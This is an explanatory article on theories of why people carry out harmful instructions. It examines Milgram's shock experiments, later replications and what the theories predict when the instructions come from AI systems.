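# Why people follow harmful instructions from AI systems and who bears responsibility

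## Two explanations of why people carry out harmful orders

Researchers who study obedience try to explain why people carry out instructions that harm someone else when nobody forces them to. In the most famous studies, run at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell volunteers to give a man electric shocks of increasing strength. The shocks were fake, though Milgram did not tell the volunteers this, and in the standard versions roughly two thirds of them continued to the highest level. Most researchers accept that the effect is real but disagree about its cause. Their disagreement now matters in practice because instructions also come from scoring programs, robots and chatbots.

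Suppose a program that scores benefits claims for fraud flags a family with two children. An instruction to stop the payment appears on a clerk's screen, and she stops it, although the family's papers look in order. She may feel bound to comply because the department relies on these instructions and she thinks it is not her place to overrule them. She may believe in the campaign against fraud and be glad to do her part. She may think the decision is wrong but dread arguing with the supervisor at the next desk. Or she may think the program is better than she is at spotting fraud.

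The clerk presses the same key whatever her motive, so an onlooker can tell the motives apart only when circumstances change. If she learned that the program is wrong half the time, trust in it would no longer give her a reason to stop the payment, but a sense of obligation still would. If the department relabeled its instructions as advice, she would no longer have that obligation, but she could still trust the program. A clerk who only feared a scene with her supervisor could refuse once the supervisor moved to another building. A clerk who believed in the cause would lose her reason to comply if she learned that the department wanted to save money and did not much care who was cheating.

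Three terms distinguish these cases. *Compliance* means doing as instructed, whatever the motive. Reicher and Haslam (2013), in *Towards a 'Science of Movement'*, chose this neutral term because "obedience" implies something about the person's state of mind. *Obedience* is narrower and means doing what an authority demands although one would not have chosen to do it. Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023), in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, list its components as a legitimate authority, a demand that the person sees as immoral, an inner conflict, and a resolution of that conflict in the authority's favour. *Reliance* means following a source because one believes that it is right. A clerk who relies on the program has no wish to refuse, so she has no conflict to resolve and a right to refuse would be of little use to her.

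### The agentic state

Milgram had no theory when he began. He varied the situation condition by condition and arrived at an overarching explanation only in 1974 (Gibson, 2019, *The Obedience Experiments*). He took it from cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, in which a self-regulating unit can work inside a hierarchy only if it gives up some control to the level above. Milgram thought people do this through a change of attitude. On entering a system of authority, a person stops seeing the action as his own and sees himself as "an agent for carrying out another person's wishes". Milgram called this condition the agentic state, the opposite of autonomy.

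The shift has three preconditions, which matter a good deal when a machine gives the instruction. First, the person must see someone as the legitimate source of control in that setting. This authority comes from a position rather than personal qualities, so it doesn't require prestige. A theatre usher, for example, has it inside the theatre and nowhere else. Second, the person must have entered the authority's domain, preferably by choice, because volunteering creates a sense of commitment. Third, the order must roughly fit the authority's job. A captain can order a soldier into danger but cannot order him to embrace his girlfriend.

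Milgram writes in *The Perils of Obedience* that a person in the agentic state feels responsible *to* the authority but not *for* the content of the orders. The person still has a conscience but applies it to how well they are doing the job, so a clerk might feel ashamed of a backlog but untroubled by what happens to the family. One of Milgram's volunteers kept protesting that something had happened to the man in the next room. The volunteer asked whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility, was told that he did, and continued to the last switch.

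Stress is awkward for this theory. Someone who had wholly become an instrument would be calm, and many volunteers trembled and sweated. Milgram's answer was that the shift in his laboratory was only partial, a light doze compared with the deep sleep that a totalitarian state can induce. He put the balance of forces into a small formula. Let *B* stand for the binding factors that hold a person in place, such as the promise to help and the small size of each step from one shock to the next. Let *s* stand for strain, which comes from the victim's cries and the person's own values, and *r* for whatever relieves strain short of refusal, such as looking away or grumbling. Then

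- the person obeys when *B* > *s* − *r*;
- the person disobeys when *B* < *s* − *r*.

The formula is useful for sorting the features of a situation, but it is a weak test because none of its three quantities has a unit or a measure independent of the behaviour the formula is meant to explain.

In Milgram's theory, the agentic person does what the order requires and has no motive of his own to do more. The theory predicts that an instruction works when it is a command from a legitimate authority, and works better if the authority takes the blame. Critics object that the *prods*, the scripted sentences the experimenter used to urge hesitant volunteers on, were mostly polite, and that the one outright order worked worst. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) defends Milgram, arguing that a courteous request from a superior is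 an order in all but form, and that the blunt order also broke an earlier promise that volunteers could leave whenever they liked. The defence is plausible, but if requests count as commands whenever they succeed, the theory no longer makes any definite prediction about which wording will work.

### Engaged followership

Haslam and Reicher, social psychologists at the universities of Queensland and St Andrews, think that Milgram was wrong about the psychology and that people who do harm on instruction still use their judgement. In *Questioning authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney trace the harm to identification with a group and commitment to its cause, which the person believes to be noble and worthwhile. *Identification* means seeing oneself as belonging with a person, group or cause and taking its goals as one's own. The idea comes from social identity theory, which holds that people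 define themselves partly through their groups and, when they think as members, act on what the group stands for.

Reicher and Haslam's account also considers how people relate to the victim, which the agentic state explanation leaves out. In Milgram's study, an experimenter asked volunteers to continue while a man behind a wall demanded to be let out. According to Reicher and Haslam, whom the volunteers listened to depended on whether they saw themselves as partners in a scientific project or as fellow citizens of the man. Compliance should therefore depend on how much more strongly people identify with the experimenter than with the victim. A clerk who grew up on benefits might believe in fighting fraud as firmly as her colleagues do but still pay the family because she identifies with them.

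An engaged follower feels responsible, and may be proud of it. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, say that such people even want others to hold them accountable, as long as those in power approve. Engaged followers also work out what their leaders would want and do it unasked, which Reicher, Haslam and Smith (2012), in *Working Toward the Experimenter*, call creative followership. The historical example is Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps. He pleaded that he had followed orders, but historians have found that he worked out much of the detail himself and defied his superior Heinrich Himmler when he thought Himmler was becoming too lenient. At the benefits office, a clerk with this kind of initiative would stop the payment and then go through the family's older claims looking for more.

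Such a person responds to appeals to the common purpose. Bare orders do badly because they split "we" into "I" and "you", which turns the person giving them from a partner into someone imposing his will. A notice telling the clerk that each check protects money for families in need should therefore work better than one telling her that she has no choice.

Critics of both theories cite the volunteers' distress as evidence. Reicher and Haslam argue against Milgram that people who attended only to the authority would have been calm. Grzyb and Dolinski argue against Haslam and Reicher that people who believed in the work should not have needed so much urging. Neither argument is decisive, because both theories allow for conflict at the start, but they differ on how people feel afterward. According to Götz and colleagues, Milgram's theory predicts that an agentic person goes from distress to a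 neutral state while obeying and becomes distressed again once the task is over, while Haslam and Reicher's predicts that an engaged follower feels better and better, and best at the end.

People's later accounts of their motives are poor evidence for either explanation. Grzyb and Dolinski suspect that volunteers who said they were serving science were protecting their self-esteem. Haslam and Reicher note that Nazi officials who wanted to look less guilty had good reason to plead obedience.

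### Avoiding a clash, and trusting the source

A simpler explanation, the *confrontation account*, is that people continue because refusing is embarrassing and means an awkward clash with the person in front of them. Milgram wrote that his volunteers feared seeming arrogant, untoward and rude if they broke off, and that some did not want to hurt the experimenter's feelings. He considered this one of several binding factors. In the confrontation account, it is the main factor, and no change of mental state is involved.

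Someone in this position can think the act is wrong and feel responsible throughout. They are under great stress, both about the victim and about speaking up, so the stress should ease soon after they refuse. If they show any initiative, they use it for quiet sabotage. Some volunteers touched the switches as briefly as they could, and some stressed the right answer while reading the list aloud to the man in the next room. Our clerk might stop the payment but slip an appeal form into the envelope. Such behaviour fits badly with belief in a cause, and not very well with the idea that the person no longer feels the act is their own. On this account, the presence of the person giving the instruction should matter a great deal, and its wording hardly at all.

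A person can rely on an expert without feeling pressure or loyalty. The experimenter at Yale assured volunteers that the shocks were painful but not dangerous, and a volunteer who believed him had much less reason to stop. According to The Psychologist, Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz analysed interviews recorded straight after the sessions and found that most participants doubted that anyone had been seriously harmed. This doesn't quite prove reliance, because participants could have doubted the harm either because they trusted the experimenter or because they realised the shocks were fake.

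A person who relies on a source feels the ordinary responsibility of someone who made a judgement and may have made it badly. She feels little stress unless her own evidence points the other way. She keeps her initiative because the goal is still hers and the source only informs her about it. Reasons and a good track record persuade her, and an order makes her no more likely to comply. Her typical failure is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or against other evidence. It does damage when, for example, a clerk has sound papers in front of her but accepts the fraud flag on her screen.

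Feeling responsible differs from being responsible, which has at least three senses. *Causal* responsibility extends to everything that helped bring about the harm, including the clerk's keystroke, the program's score, the engineer who set the threshold and the manager who bought the software. *Moral* responsibility falls on those whom others can fairly blame, which usually requires some knowledge of what one is doing and some control over it. Where a machine shaped the decision, perhaps nobody had enough of both, and philosophers call this a responsibility gap. *Legal* responsibility is whatever statutes and courts attach to the conduct. It can fall on an employer who did nothing blameworthy, and it is the sense at issue when an accused person pleads superior orders. A clerk who sincerely feels like an instrument may be responsible in all three senses. Gibson, however, reads Milgram as implying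 that the agentic state limits how far one can hold a person responsible, while Haslam and Reicher want such people judged as willing participants.

### When the instruction comes from a machine

Both main theories grew out of encounters between human beings, so their predictions about machines take some working out.

The agentic state is hard to apply to a program, which holds no office and cannot take the blame. A message on the screen accepting full responsibility would be empty, since nobody can dismiss or sue a program. So either the transfer of responsibility fails and obedience drops, or responsibility passes through the program to the institution behind it. Milgram's own account favours the second possibility wherever there is a visible institution. He thought that modern life trains people to respond to impersonal authority, such as a rank or a uniform, and a department's logo on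 a login page is not so different. In his formula, a screen has two opposing effects. It removes the embarrassment of refusing someone to his face, which lowers *B*, but it also hides the family from the clerk, which lowers *s*. The net effect on obedience depends on which falls further.

According to the theory of engaged followership, people follow those who represent "us", so whether staff comply with an AI system should depend mainly on whether they see it as part of their group. They should comply less with a program that head office imposed on a reluctant team than with a trusted colleague. But the theory also involves identification with a cause, so staff could still comply with a program that visibly serves a goal they share, even if nobody regards it as a colleague. *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms* states the underlying claim that greater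 identification with the experimenter leads to greater obedience, but adds that studies have not always replicated it.

The confrontation account makes the clearest prediction, which is that compliance should fall sharply when the instructions come from a program, because a program has no feelings to hurt. This holds only if people don't have to explain their refusal to another person. If a supervisor asks about every override, refusing still leads to an awkward conversation.

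Reliance depends on how accurate people believe the source is, whether it is a person or a program. They may well believe a program is more accurate than their boss.

| Explanation | Prediction when a machine instructs | What should raise compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic state | Obedience falls, or attaches to the institution behind the machine | A legitimate institution that takes responsibility |
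| Engaged followership | Lower if the machine seems an outsider, higher if it serves a shared goal | Appeals to a cause that people hold as their own |
| Confrontation account | Sharp fall | A person nearby whom one would have to contradict |
| Reliance | Follows believed accuracy | A good track record, convincing reasons |

Several explanations could account for fewer people obeying a robot than a human experimenter. People may be unable to shift responsibility onto the robot, may see it as an outsider, or may have no one to offend by refusing. They may also rely on it less if they think robots make more mistakes. An experiment that only replaces the human with a machine therefore does little to separate these explanations. If compliance hardly fell, however, that would be strong evidence against the view that people obey to avoid confrontation. To separate the other explanations, researchers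 have to use the same machine throughout and vary whom it acts for, what purpose it serves or how often it errs. If people keep complying after watching it fail, reliance does not explain their compliance.

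## Milgram's shock experiments and what their records show

Between August 1961 and May 1962, Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment with 780 volunteers. He taped sessions, interviewed people afterwards and kept his notes. Yale opened the archive in 1997, and supporters of every explanation have since searched it for evidence.

### The procedure

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version of the experiment. Forty men aged 20 to 50 had answered an advertisement or a letter asking for help with a study of memory. Each was paid $4.50 for coming to the laboratory and could keep it whatever happened afterwards. There he met the experimenter, played by a biology teacher in a grey technician's coat, and a mild-mannered accountant who seemed to be another volunteer but was working for Milgram. The volunteer and the accountant drew slips to decide who would be the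 teacher and who the learner. Both slips said "Teacher", so the volunteer always got that role.

The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. He said the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage. The volunteer then sat down at a shock generator with 30 switches, which went from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". To make the machine convincing, the experimenter gave the volunteer a real shock of 45 volts.

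The volunteer read out a list of word pairs, then the first word of each pair with four possible partners. The learner answered by pressing one of four switches. After each wrong answer, the volunteer had to announce the voltage and give a shock one level higher than the last. The learner followed a script with about three wrong answers for every right one, and silence counted as wrong.

In this first version the learner made no sound until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall. He pounded again at 315 volts and made no further sound. In later versions he protested aloud. The best known of these is Milgram's condition 5, which researchers call the new baseline. In that version the learner mentioned heart trouble before the session began. *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) reports that he refused to go on at 150 volts because his heart was bothering him, and that at 330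 volts he was screaming for someone to let him out.

When a volunteer balked, the experimenter used up to four prods in order, moving to the next only if the previous one failed. The first was a polite request to continue, and the second added that the experiment required it. The third called it "absolutely essential" to go on, and the fourth was "You have no other choice, you must go on". A volunteer who still refused after the fourth prod could leave. If a volunteer gave in but balked again later, the experimenter started over with the first prod.

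In the first version, 26 of the 40 men (65 percent) continued to the maximum of 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Yale psychology students who had read a description of the study expected about one person in a hundred to reach the maximum. In Condition 5 and in a condition with 40 women, 26 of the 40 participants also reached it, which is one reason "65 percent" became the famous figure.

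When the learner could speak, the people who refused tended to do so at 150 volts, when he first asked to leave. Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, pooled eight conditions and found that refusal was most likely at this point in all of them. The learner's growing cries of pain had no similar effect. Künstler (2024), in *Understanding the Actions of Milgram's Subjects*, cites a count by the psychologist Jerry Burger for one group of 40. One person stopped before 150 volts and six stopped right after it. Of the 33 who went on, 79 percent continued to the final shock.

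This finding counts against the idea that volunteers attended only to the authority, since they evidently listened to the learner too. It also fits fairly well with the idea that they relied on the experimenter. He had told them to expect pain, so cries of pain gave them no reason to doubt him, but he had not told them that the learner would withdraw his consent.

### Which changes moved the rate

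*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of Milgram's 23 conditions into one analysis. (The first author is Nick Haslam of Melbourne, not the Alexander Haslam who developed the theory of engaged followership.) The analysis left out the two conditions in which going to 450 volts meant defying the experimenter. In one of these, the experimenter told the volunteer to stop while the learner urged him to continue, and all 20 volunteers stopped. Of the 740 people in the other 21 conditions, 323 (43.6 percent) went to 450 volts, so most refused at some point.

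The share of people who went to the maximum shock ranged from 2.5 percent to 92.5 percent across conditions. With only 20 or 40 people in each condition, some of the differences are probably noise. Conditions 5 and 6 used the same script with different actors, and their rates were 65 percent and 50 percent. Nick Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of moving the experiment from Yale to a dingy commercial office in Bridgeport. The rate there was 47.5 percent, or 19 people out of 40, one fewer than in condition 6. Textbooks often report this as a fall, and Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher cite it as a sign of weaker identification.

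They did find eight features that mattered. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature multiplies the odds of an outcome when the others stay constant. For example, a multiplier of 0.06 reduces a 50% chance of going to 450 volts to about 6%. The table lists seven of the eight features, with multipliers calculated from the published coefficients.

| Feature | Rate with it | Rate without it | Odds multiplied by |
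|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers may choose the shock level | 12% | 49% | 0.06 |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 10% | 46% | 0.08 |
| Someone else presses the switch | 93% | 41% | 9.2 |
| The learner is a friend or relative | 15% | 44% | 0.13 |
| Two experimenters contradict each other | 20% | 44% | 0.13 |
| The experimenter leaves the room | 33% | 46% | 0.32 |
| A fellow volunteer takes charge | 38% | 44% | 3.9 |

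The eighth feature was how close the learner was to the volunteer. The obedience rate was 65 percent when volunteers heard only pounding on the wall and 62.5 percent when they heard his voice. It fell to 40 percent when he sat in the same room, and to 30 percent when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate.

Milgram's theory is best at explaining the effect of the experimenter's instructions. When volunteers could choose the shock level freely, one in 40 gave the strongest shock. In another condition, a volunteer and two actors, all playing teachers, each proposed a level, and the lowest proposal was used. The actors always proposed going higher, but only seven of 40 volunteers went up to the strongest shock. Both results fit Milgram's theory, since no authority had demanded stronger shocks. An engaged follower might have chosen them without being told to. But nobody had told these volunteers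 that science needed strong shocks, so an engaged follower could also have stayed at the low levels with a clear conscience.

The theory also fits the condition in which an actor pressed the switch and the volunteer only read out the word pairs. Thirty-seven of 40 volunteers continued to the end, and someone with a clerical part in the harm could plausibly feel that another person was responsible for it. The theory also fits the condition in which experimenters gave contradictory orders, because volunteers then had no single authority to act for.

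Milgram's data contain little evidence that legitimacy matters in itself. In two conditions, the experimenter left and an actor posing as a fellow volunteer proposed the shocks. When the experimenter had put this man in charge, 11 of 20 volunteers gave the maximum shock. When the man only made suggestions, four of 20 did. Nobody gave an order in that second condition, which may be the whole reason for its low rate, though textbooks usually cite it as proof that people ignore an illegitimate authority. The regression suggests that having a peer in charge raised compliance. Nick Haslam and his coauthors warn that this may be unreliable, since the features overlap and the raw rates barely differ. Milgram could also argue that the appointed man got his authority from the experimenter.

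Engaged followership better explains how the learner affects compliance, which Milgram's theory explains only as added strain from closeness. If compliance depends on whom people identify with, it should fall when the learner is a friend or sits within reach, and it did. It should also fall when other teachers side with him. The effect of friendship is weak evidence for any particular theory, though, because almost everyone would expect people to be more reluctant to shock a friend. Features of the experimenter and of the bond between teacher and learner predicted compliance about equally well, so an explanation that considers only one of them is incomplete.

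The evidence for reliance is mixed. Experts who contradicted each other were less convincing, as expected if volunteers relied on them. But if volunteers judged the danger for themselves, they should have been more careful with a man who said at the start that he had heart trouble, and this made no difference once the other features were held constant. Perhaps they took the experimenter's word that the shocks were safe for him too.

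### Refusing to the experimenter's face

Testing the confrontation account requires conditions in which people could stop without confronting the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski report a comparison from a paper by Künstler. On average, 54.61 percent of volunteers continued to the highest shock level when they could stop only by clashing with the experimenter, compared with 11.25 percent when no clash was necessary.

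The gap is large, but it does not isolate the effect of embarrassment. Volunteers who may pick any shock level have neither a person to contradict nor an order to obey, and Milgram's theory predicts a low rate from the missing order alone. A fair test would give volunteers the same orders without having a person deliver them.

In two of Milgram's conditions, the experimenter explained the study, was called away and left a telephone number. In one of them he also left recorded instructions. Nine of 40 volunteers went to 450 volts without the recording and 15 of 40 with it. The combined rate was 30 percent, about half the rate in the comparable condition with the experimenter present. Fear of a clash with the experimenter can explain the drop, although an absent experimenter also has less authority and may inspire less loyalty. Fear of a clash does not explain as easily why 24 people carried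 on with nobody in the room to offend, unless they were worried about what he would say when he came back.

In the condition with two rebellious teachers, the experimenter stayed in the room and urged the volunteer to continue, so refusing still meant defying him face to face. Thirty-six of the 40 volunteers refused. The other teachers' refusals may have made the confrontation less embarrassing, or they may have shown the volunteers that refusing was right.

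### Ratings of identification

Milgram never measured identification, so Reicher and colleagues estimated it afterwards. They gave social psychologists and students descriptions of 15 of Milgram's conditions and asked how far each would lead a volunteer to identify with the experimenter and his science, and how far with the learner and the general community. More volunteers had gone to 450 volts in conditions with higher estimated identification with the experimenter, and fewer in conditions with higher estimated identification with the learner. Alexander Haslam and colleagues describe both correlations as strong.

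They also concede that these ratings are estimates made after the event. The raters were imagining what strangers had felt half a century earlier, and the psychologists among them may well have known Milgram's results. A rater who expected people to stop in a particular condition could easily have given it a low score for identification with the experimenter. The correlations give the theory some support, since it puts the conditions in roughly the right order, but they don't show that identification caused the differences.

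Grzyb and Dolinski found a more specific problem in the ratings for condition 5. The experts estimated that volunteers would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter. The theory then implies that most should have refused, yet this condition had one of the highest obedience rates. A defender could reply that the two scales have no common zero point, so a five for the experimenter and a six for the learner need not mean that volunteers identified more with the learner. The ranking of conditions could still be right. With that reply, the defender can keep the correlation but must drop the claim that volunteers side with whoever they identify with more, in the experiment that the theory most needs to explain.

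### The fourth prod

Researchers can compare how volunteers responded to each of the experimenter's prods. The fourth, "You have no other choice", was the only outright order, and it nearly always failed. In the transcripts that Haslam, Reicher and Millard print, volunteers answer that they do have a choice, and stop. In Burger's replication, which was published in 2009 and ended at 150 volts, volunteers also stopped every time the experimenter used the fourth prod. Haslam and Reicher contrast this with the second prod, which appeals to the needs of the experiment and often worked. They conclude that people continued because they believed that what they were doing was important.

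The comparison is unfair because only people who had already resisted three times heard the fourth prod. They were the most determined refusers, so any fourth prod might have failed. Alexander Haslam and his coauthors acknowledge this, and they cite a later experiment that gave different prods to different people and again found the fourth prod, a direct order, least effective.

The objection that the fourth prod broke a promise fits modern studies better than Milgram's original. Grzyb and Dolinski told their volunteers at least three times that they could withdraw. Milgram's 1963 account includes an assurance that volunteers could keep the money whatever happened, but none that they could leave whenever they liked. Some may have inferred from the assurance about money that they could leave. But at least in the first version, the experimenter did not break an explicit promise when he told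 a volunteer he had no choice.

The experimenter gave an order before the first shock, when he told the volunteer to go one level higher after each wrong answer. Milgram called this "the key command", but both sides tend to look for orders only in the prods. A volunteer who went to the end without hesitating was following that command throughout and needed no further urging. The psychologist Stephen Gibson found such a case in the archive. In the condition where the teacher held the learner's hand on the shock plate, one volunteer gave every shock without a single prod.

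Künstler builds on this to offer a separate explanation, that volunteers were applying rules they had accepted at the start. A rule is general and can be impersonal, whereas an order comes from one person to another, so the volunteers need not have thought they were obeying anybody. Once they had accepted the rules, each wrong answer obliged them to give the next shock. By prodding a hesitant volunteer, the experimenter was refusing to release him from his commitment. This would explain why polite prods could work, but Künstler himself calls his account a research program that is still too imprecise to count as a theory.

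Recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four prods and added arguments of his own. Many volunteers were therefore in something closer to a negotiation than Milgram's published method suggests, so it is risky to conclude much from whether any one sentence worked.

### What volunteers said afterwards

Some of Haslam and Reicher's most compelling evidence comes from what participants told Milgram after the study. In one typical reply, a participant wrote "I am happy to have been of service" and urged Milgram to continue as long as good could come of it. An engaged follower would talk this way. But Milgram had already praised participants for their contribution to science, and Haslam and Reicher argue that this praise eased their doubts about what they had done. The replies are therefore good evidence that people will accept a noble account of their behaviour when someone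 offers it, but much weaker evidence of what participants were thinking during the experiment.

Hollander and Turowetz analysed interviews held closer to the event, in which participants gave many different reasons. Many said they had trusted the experimenter not to let anyone come to harm. Haslam and Reicher answered that such trust itself comes from identification, because people trust those who represent a cause they share. Hollander and Turowetz replied that several processes had produced compliance, and that engaged followership could not account for them all.

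Their argument is stronger. Shared goals can produce trust, but a patient can also trust a surgeon's judgement without caring about advancing surgery as a field. If every case of trust counts as identification, then reliance on an expert is engaged followership by definition, and researchers could not use interviews to distinguish the two.

Participants may also have continued because they had seen through the deception, but ratings from Milgram's first group give some reason to doubt this. On a scale up to 14, the group rated the pain of the last shocks at 13.42 on average. Participants could believe the shocks were very painful and still accept the experimenter's assurance that they did no lasting damage. However, Milgram's notes suggest that participants found some of the other conditions hard to take seriously.

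Milgram also asked people to divide 100 percent of the responsibility for the learner's suffering between the learner, themselves and the experimenter. According to Grzyb and Dolinski, those who had refused held themselves mainly responsible, while those who had gone to 450 volts gave the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than they gave themselves. This counts against the agentic state theory, which implies that obedient people should have assigned most of the responsibility to the experimenter. It doesn't clearly support engaged followership either, since the people who accepted the most responsibility were the ones who had stopped.

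Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend Milgram's theory, point out that participants answered afterward, when they had had time to blame themselves, and may have felt quite differently while sitting at the shock generator. This is a reasonable caution, but the theory still lacks direct support from the participants themselves.

### What they did on the tapes

In a study published in *Political Psychology*, David Kaposi and David Sumeghy used the audio tapes to check whether volunteers carried out the memory study properly. Petrova (2026) reports in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* that they analysed 136 complete sessions from four conditions close to the baseline. Each shock was part of a five-step sequence in which the volunteer had to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. Kaposi and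 Sumeghy counted a violation when a volunteer skipped a step or performed it in a way that defeated its purpose.

None of the volunteers who went to 450 volts followed the procedure throughout. On average, they broke it in 48.4 percent of their sequences. Volunteers who eventually refused broke it in 30.6 percent of the sequences they completed before refusing, and several made no mistakes until they stopped. Violations were rare early on, rose steeply once the learner protested, and stayed frequent after he fell silent. In the sessions that went to the end, the most common violation was reading the next question while the learner was still screaming, so he could not hear it and was bound to get another shock.

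The shock was the only step that the fully compliant volunteers never skipped. These results are a problem for engaged followership, because a volunteer who believed in the study should have wanted the memory test to work. They are also a problem for Milgram, whose agentic person takes pride in doing the job well. Künstler's account of volunteers as rule-followers has the same problem, because the rules included announcing the voltage and giving the correct answer.

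Each theory can be adjusted to fit the skipped steps. Someone who believes in a cause can still make mistakes under stress. The experimenter rarely corrected a skipped step, so a person attuned to authority might have concluded that he cared only about the shocks. The confrontation account needs the least adjustment, since leaving out the correct answer provoked no reaction, while refusing to press the switch brought a prod. Kaposi and Sumeghy think the experimenter's silence was a form of coercion. In their view, he let the scientific framework break down while still demanding shocks, which left volunteers less free to choose than the term "willing followers" implies.

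They acknowledge that a tape cannot show whether someone skipped a step out of anxiety, forgetfulness or a wish to get it over with. Some of the difference between the two groups, 48.4 versus 30.6 percent, may also come from how long people stayed rather than what kind of people they were. Those who went to 450 volts completed all the late sequences, when violations were most common, whereas someone who quit at 150 volts never reached them.

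## Later experiments that test the two explanations directly

Later researchers have measured identification and feelings of responsibility directly, or have changed one factor to see whether people comply more. Ethical rules now prohibit Milgram's procedure, so each team has had to find a milder harm, such as insulting strangers in photographs or grinding up beetles.

### Working for science

If engaged followership is right, an appeal to a valued cause should work better than a bare command. Alexander Haslam and colleagues tested this in 2014 with an online task. Participants saw 30 photographs of groups of people, one after another, and had to choose an insulting adjective for each. The series began with the Ku Klux Klan and ended with a family walking in a park, so the task became steadily more unpleasant. Different participants received different prods, and Haslam and colleagues report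 that the direct order was the least effective. *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms* reports that prods mentioning the goals of science raised compliance.

The order may have failed, though, because it told people at home that they had no choice, which was plainly false when they could close the web page.

Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, kept the task but showed some participants a banner saying that a neuroscience group was running the study, and others a banner naming a social science group. Participants could quit at any photograph by clicking a small "Stop Study" button. The public tends to regard neuroscience as "harder" and more typical of science, so people who comply for the sake of science should go further when they think the study is neuroscience.

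| Study | Participants | Average number of photographs labelled | Labelled all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 postgraduates | 22.8 for neuroscience, 18.1 for social science | 39% |
| 2 | 396 paid online volunteers | 27.5 for neuroscience, 25.8 for social science | 68% |
| 3 | 382 paid online volunteers | 25.7 overall, no reliable difference | 63% |
| 4 | 306 paid online volunteers | 25.4 overall, no comparison made | 64% |

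The first study clearly supports the theory, but the second gives it very little support. Birney and colleagues recruited 520 people for the second study and excluded 124 whose comments did not show that they had understood the task. Among the rest, the difference between neuroscience and social science was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when the team included everyone.

The third study found no effect. Birney and colleagues suggest this was because it ran in December 2020, when the pandemic had raised the standing of social science. Participants did rate the two fields as equally important. But they still rated neuroscience as the harder science, by about the same margin as in the first study, and the banners were meant to convey hardness.

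In the fourth study the team dropped the banners and asked people how scientific the study had seemed. The team expected those who found it more scientific to have gone further, but the correlation was practically zero (0.01). They did find indirect links. For example, people who thought the study scientific were happier to have taken part, and happier people had labelled more photographs. But everyone answered after finishing or quitting, so going further could just as well have made people happier.

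The series is more damaging to the confrontation account. In each of the last three studies, nearly two thirds or more of the participants labelled every photograph with nobody in the room to offend, so fear of an awkward scene cannot explain their compliance. However, an adjective on a screen does little harm to the family in the park, and these participants were paid £1.50. In the third study, those who said they were mainly interested in the payment went slightly further than others.

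A stricter test of whether people obey for the sake of science is to remove the study's scientific purpose. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) modernised the shortened Milgram procedure by recruiting people online and replacing the big shock generator with a small device connected to a computer. They told some participants that the study was scientific and others that it was for marketing, and ran sessions both inside and outside a university. Neither difference significantly affected obedience, which stayed close to Milgram's levels. If participants had obeyed for the sake of science, far fewer should have obeyed when told the study was for marketing.

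Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, used real shocks to show that giving no reason at all does make a difference. Two volunteers take turns as "agent" and "victim", after the experimenter finds a shock that each of them calls painful but bearable. The agent sits in a separate room, watches the victim's hand on a screen and hears an order through headphones in each of 96 rounds. In 64 rounds the order is to give a shock. The agent presses one of two buttons, and the victim's hand twitches whenever the agent chooses the shock. Because each agent has 64 chances to refuse, the method gives a refusal rate for each person, whereas Milgram recorded the point at which each person stopped.

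Caspar tested 180 volunteers. Half got no explanation of the study's purpose. The others were told it was a control study to check whether a brain signal seen in earlier work was related to pressing buttons. The average refusal rate was 43.3 percent among those given no explanation and 20.4 percent among those given one. Paying volunteers five cents for each shock they gave lowered refusals by a similar amount, from 45.4 to 25.1 percent.

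A control study of button pressing is not a particularly noble cause. Together with the marketing result, this suggests that people want some reason for an order but do not much mind what it is. A defender of engaged followership could reply that participants identify with whatever project they have joined. That may be true, but if marketing and muscle signals count as causes, the theory is little help in predicting when people will refuse.

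### Ties to the experimenter

The theory also holds that people follow a leader they see as one of their own. Haslam and colleagues looked for this bond by restaging Milgram's study with 14 professional actors in a copy of the Yale laboratory. Each actor developed a character with a film director and knew only that the character had volunteered for a psychology experiment. All 14 went to at least 195 volts, and the average maximum was 301. Ten heard the fourth prod, and nine of those stopped immediately.

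Afterwards the actors rated how much their characters had identified with the experimenter and with the learner. The gap between the two ratings predicted the highest shock they gave, with a correlation of 0.56. Identification with the learner was the stronger predictor, with a correlation of −0.59. Identification with the experimenter had a correlation of 0.36, too weak to distinguish from chance with 14 people. An actor who had stopped early could also have inferred afterwards that the character must have felt for the learner, and two of the theory's creators were the ones asking the questions.

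Grzyb and Dolinski pointed out that Milgram's "teacher" only examined the learner and never taught anything. They expected people who had really taught the learner first to obey less. Of the 40 participants who only examined, 36 pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. The results for those who taught first only partly supported the prediction. Even a clear drop in obedience would have had two possible explanations, since teaching may restore a sense of responsibility, in line with Milgram's theory, or may simply bring the participant closer to the learner.

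Caspar used real shocks and gave her volunteers a questionnaire about their bond with the experimenter, with items such as "I feel strong ties with this experimenter". Their answers showed no relation to how often they refused. She also asked the 70 people who said they had not deliberately disobeyed why they had gone along. Thirty-one mentioned science, and the same number said that one should follow an authority.

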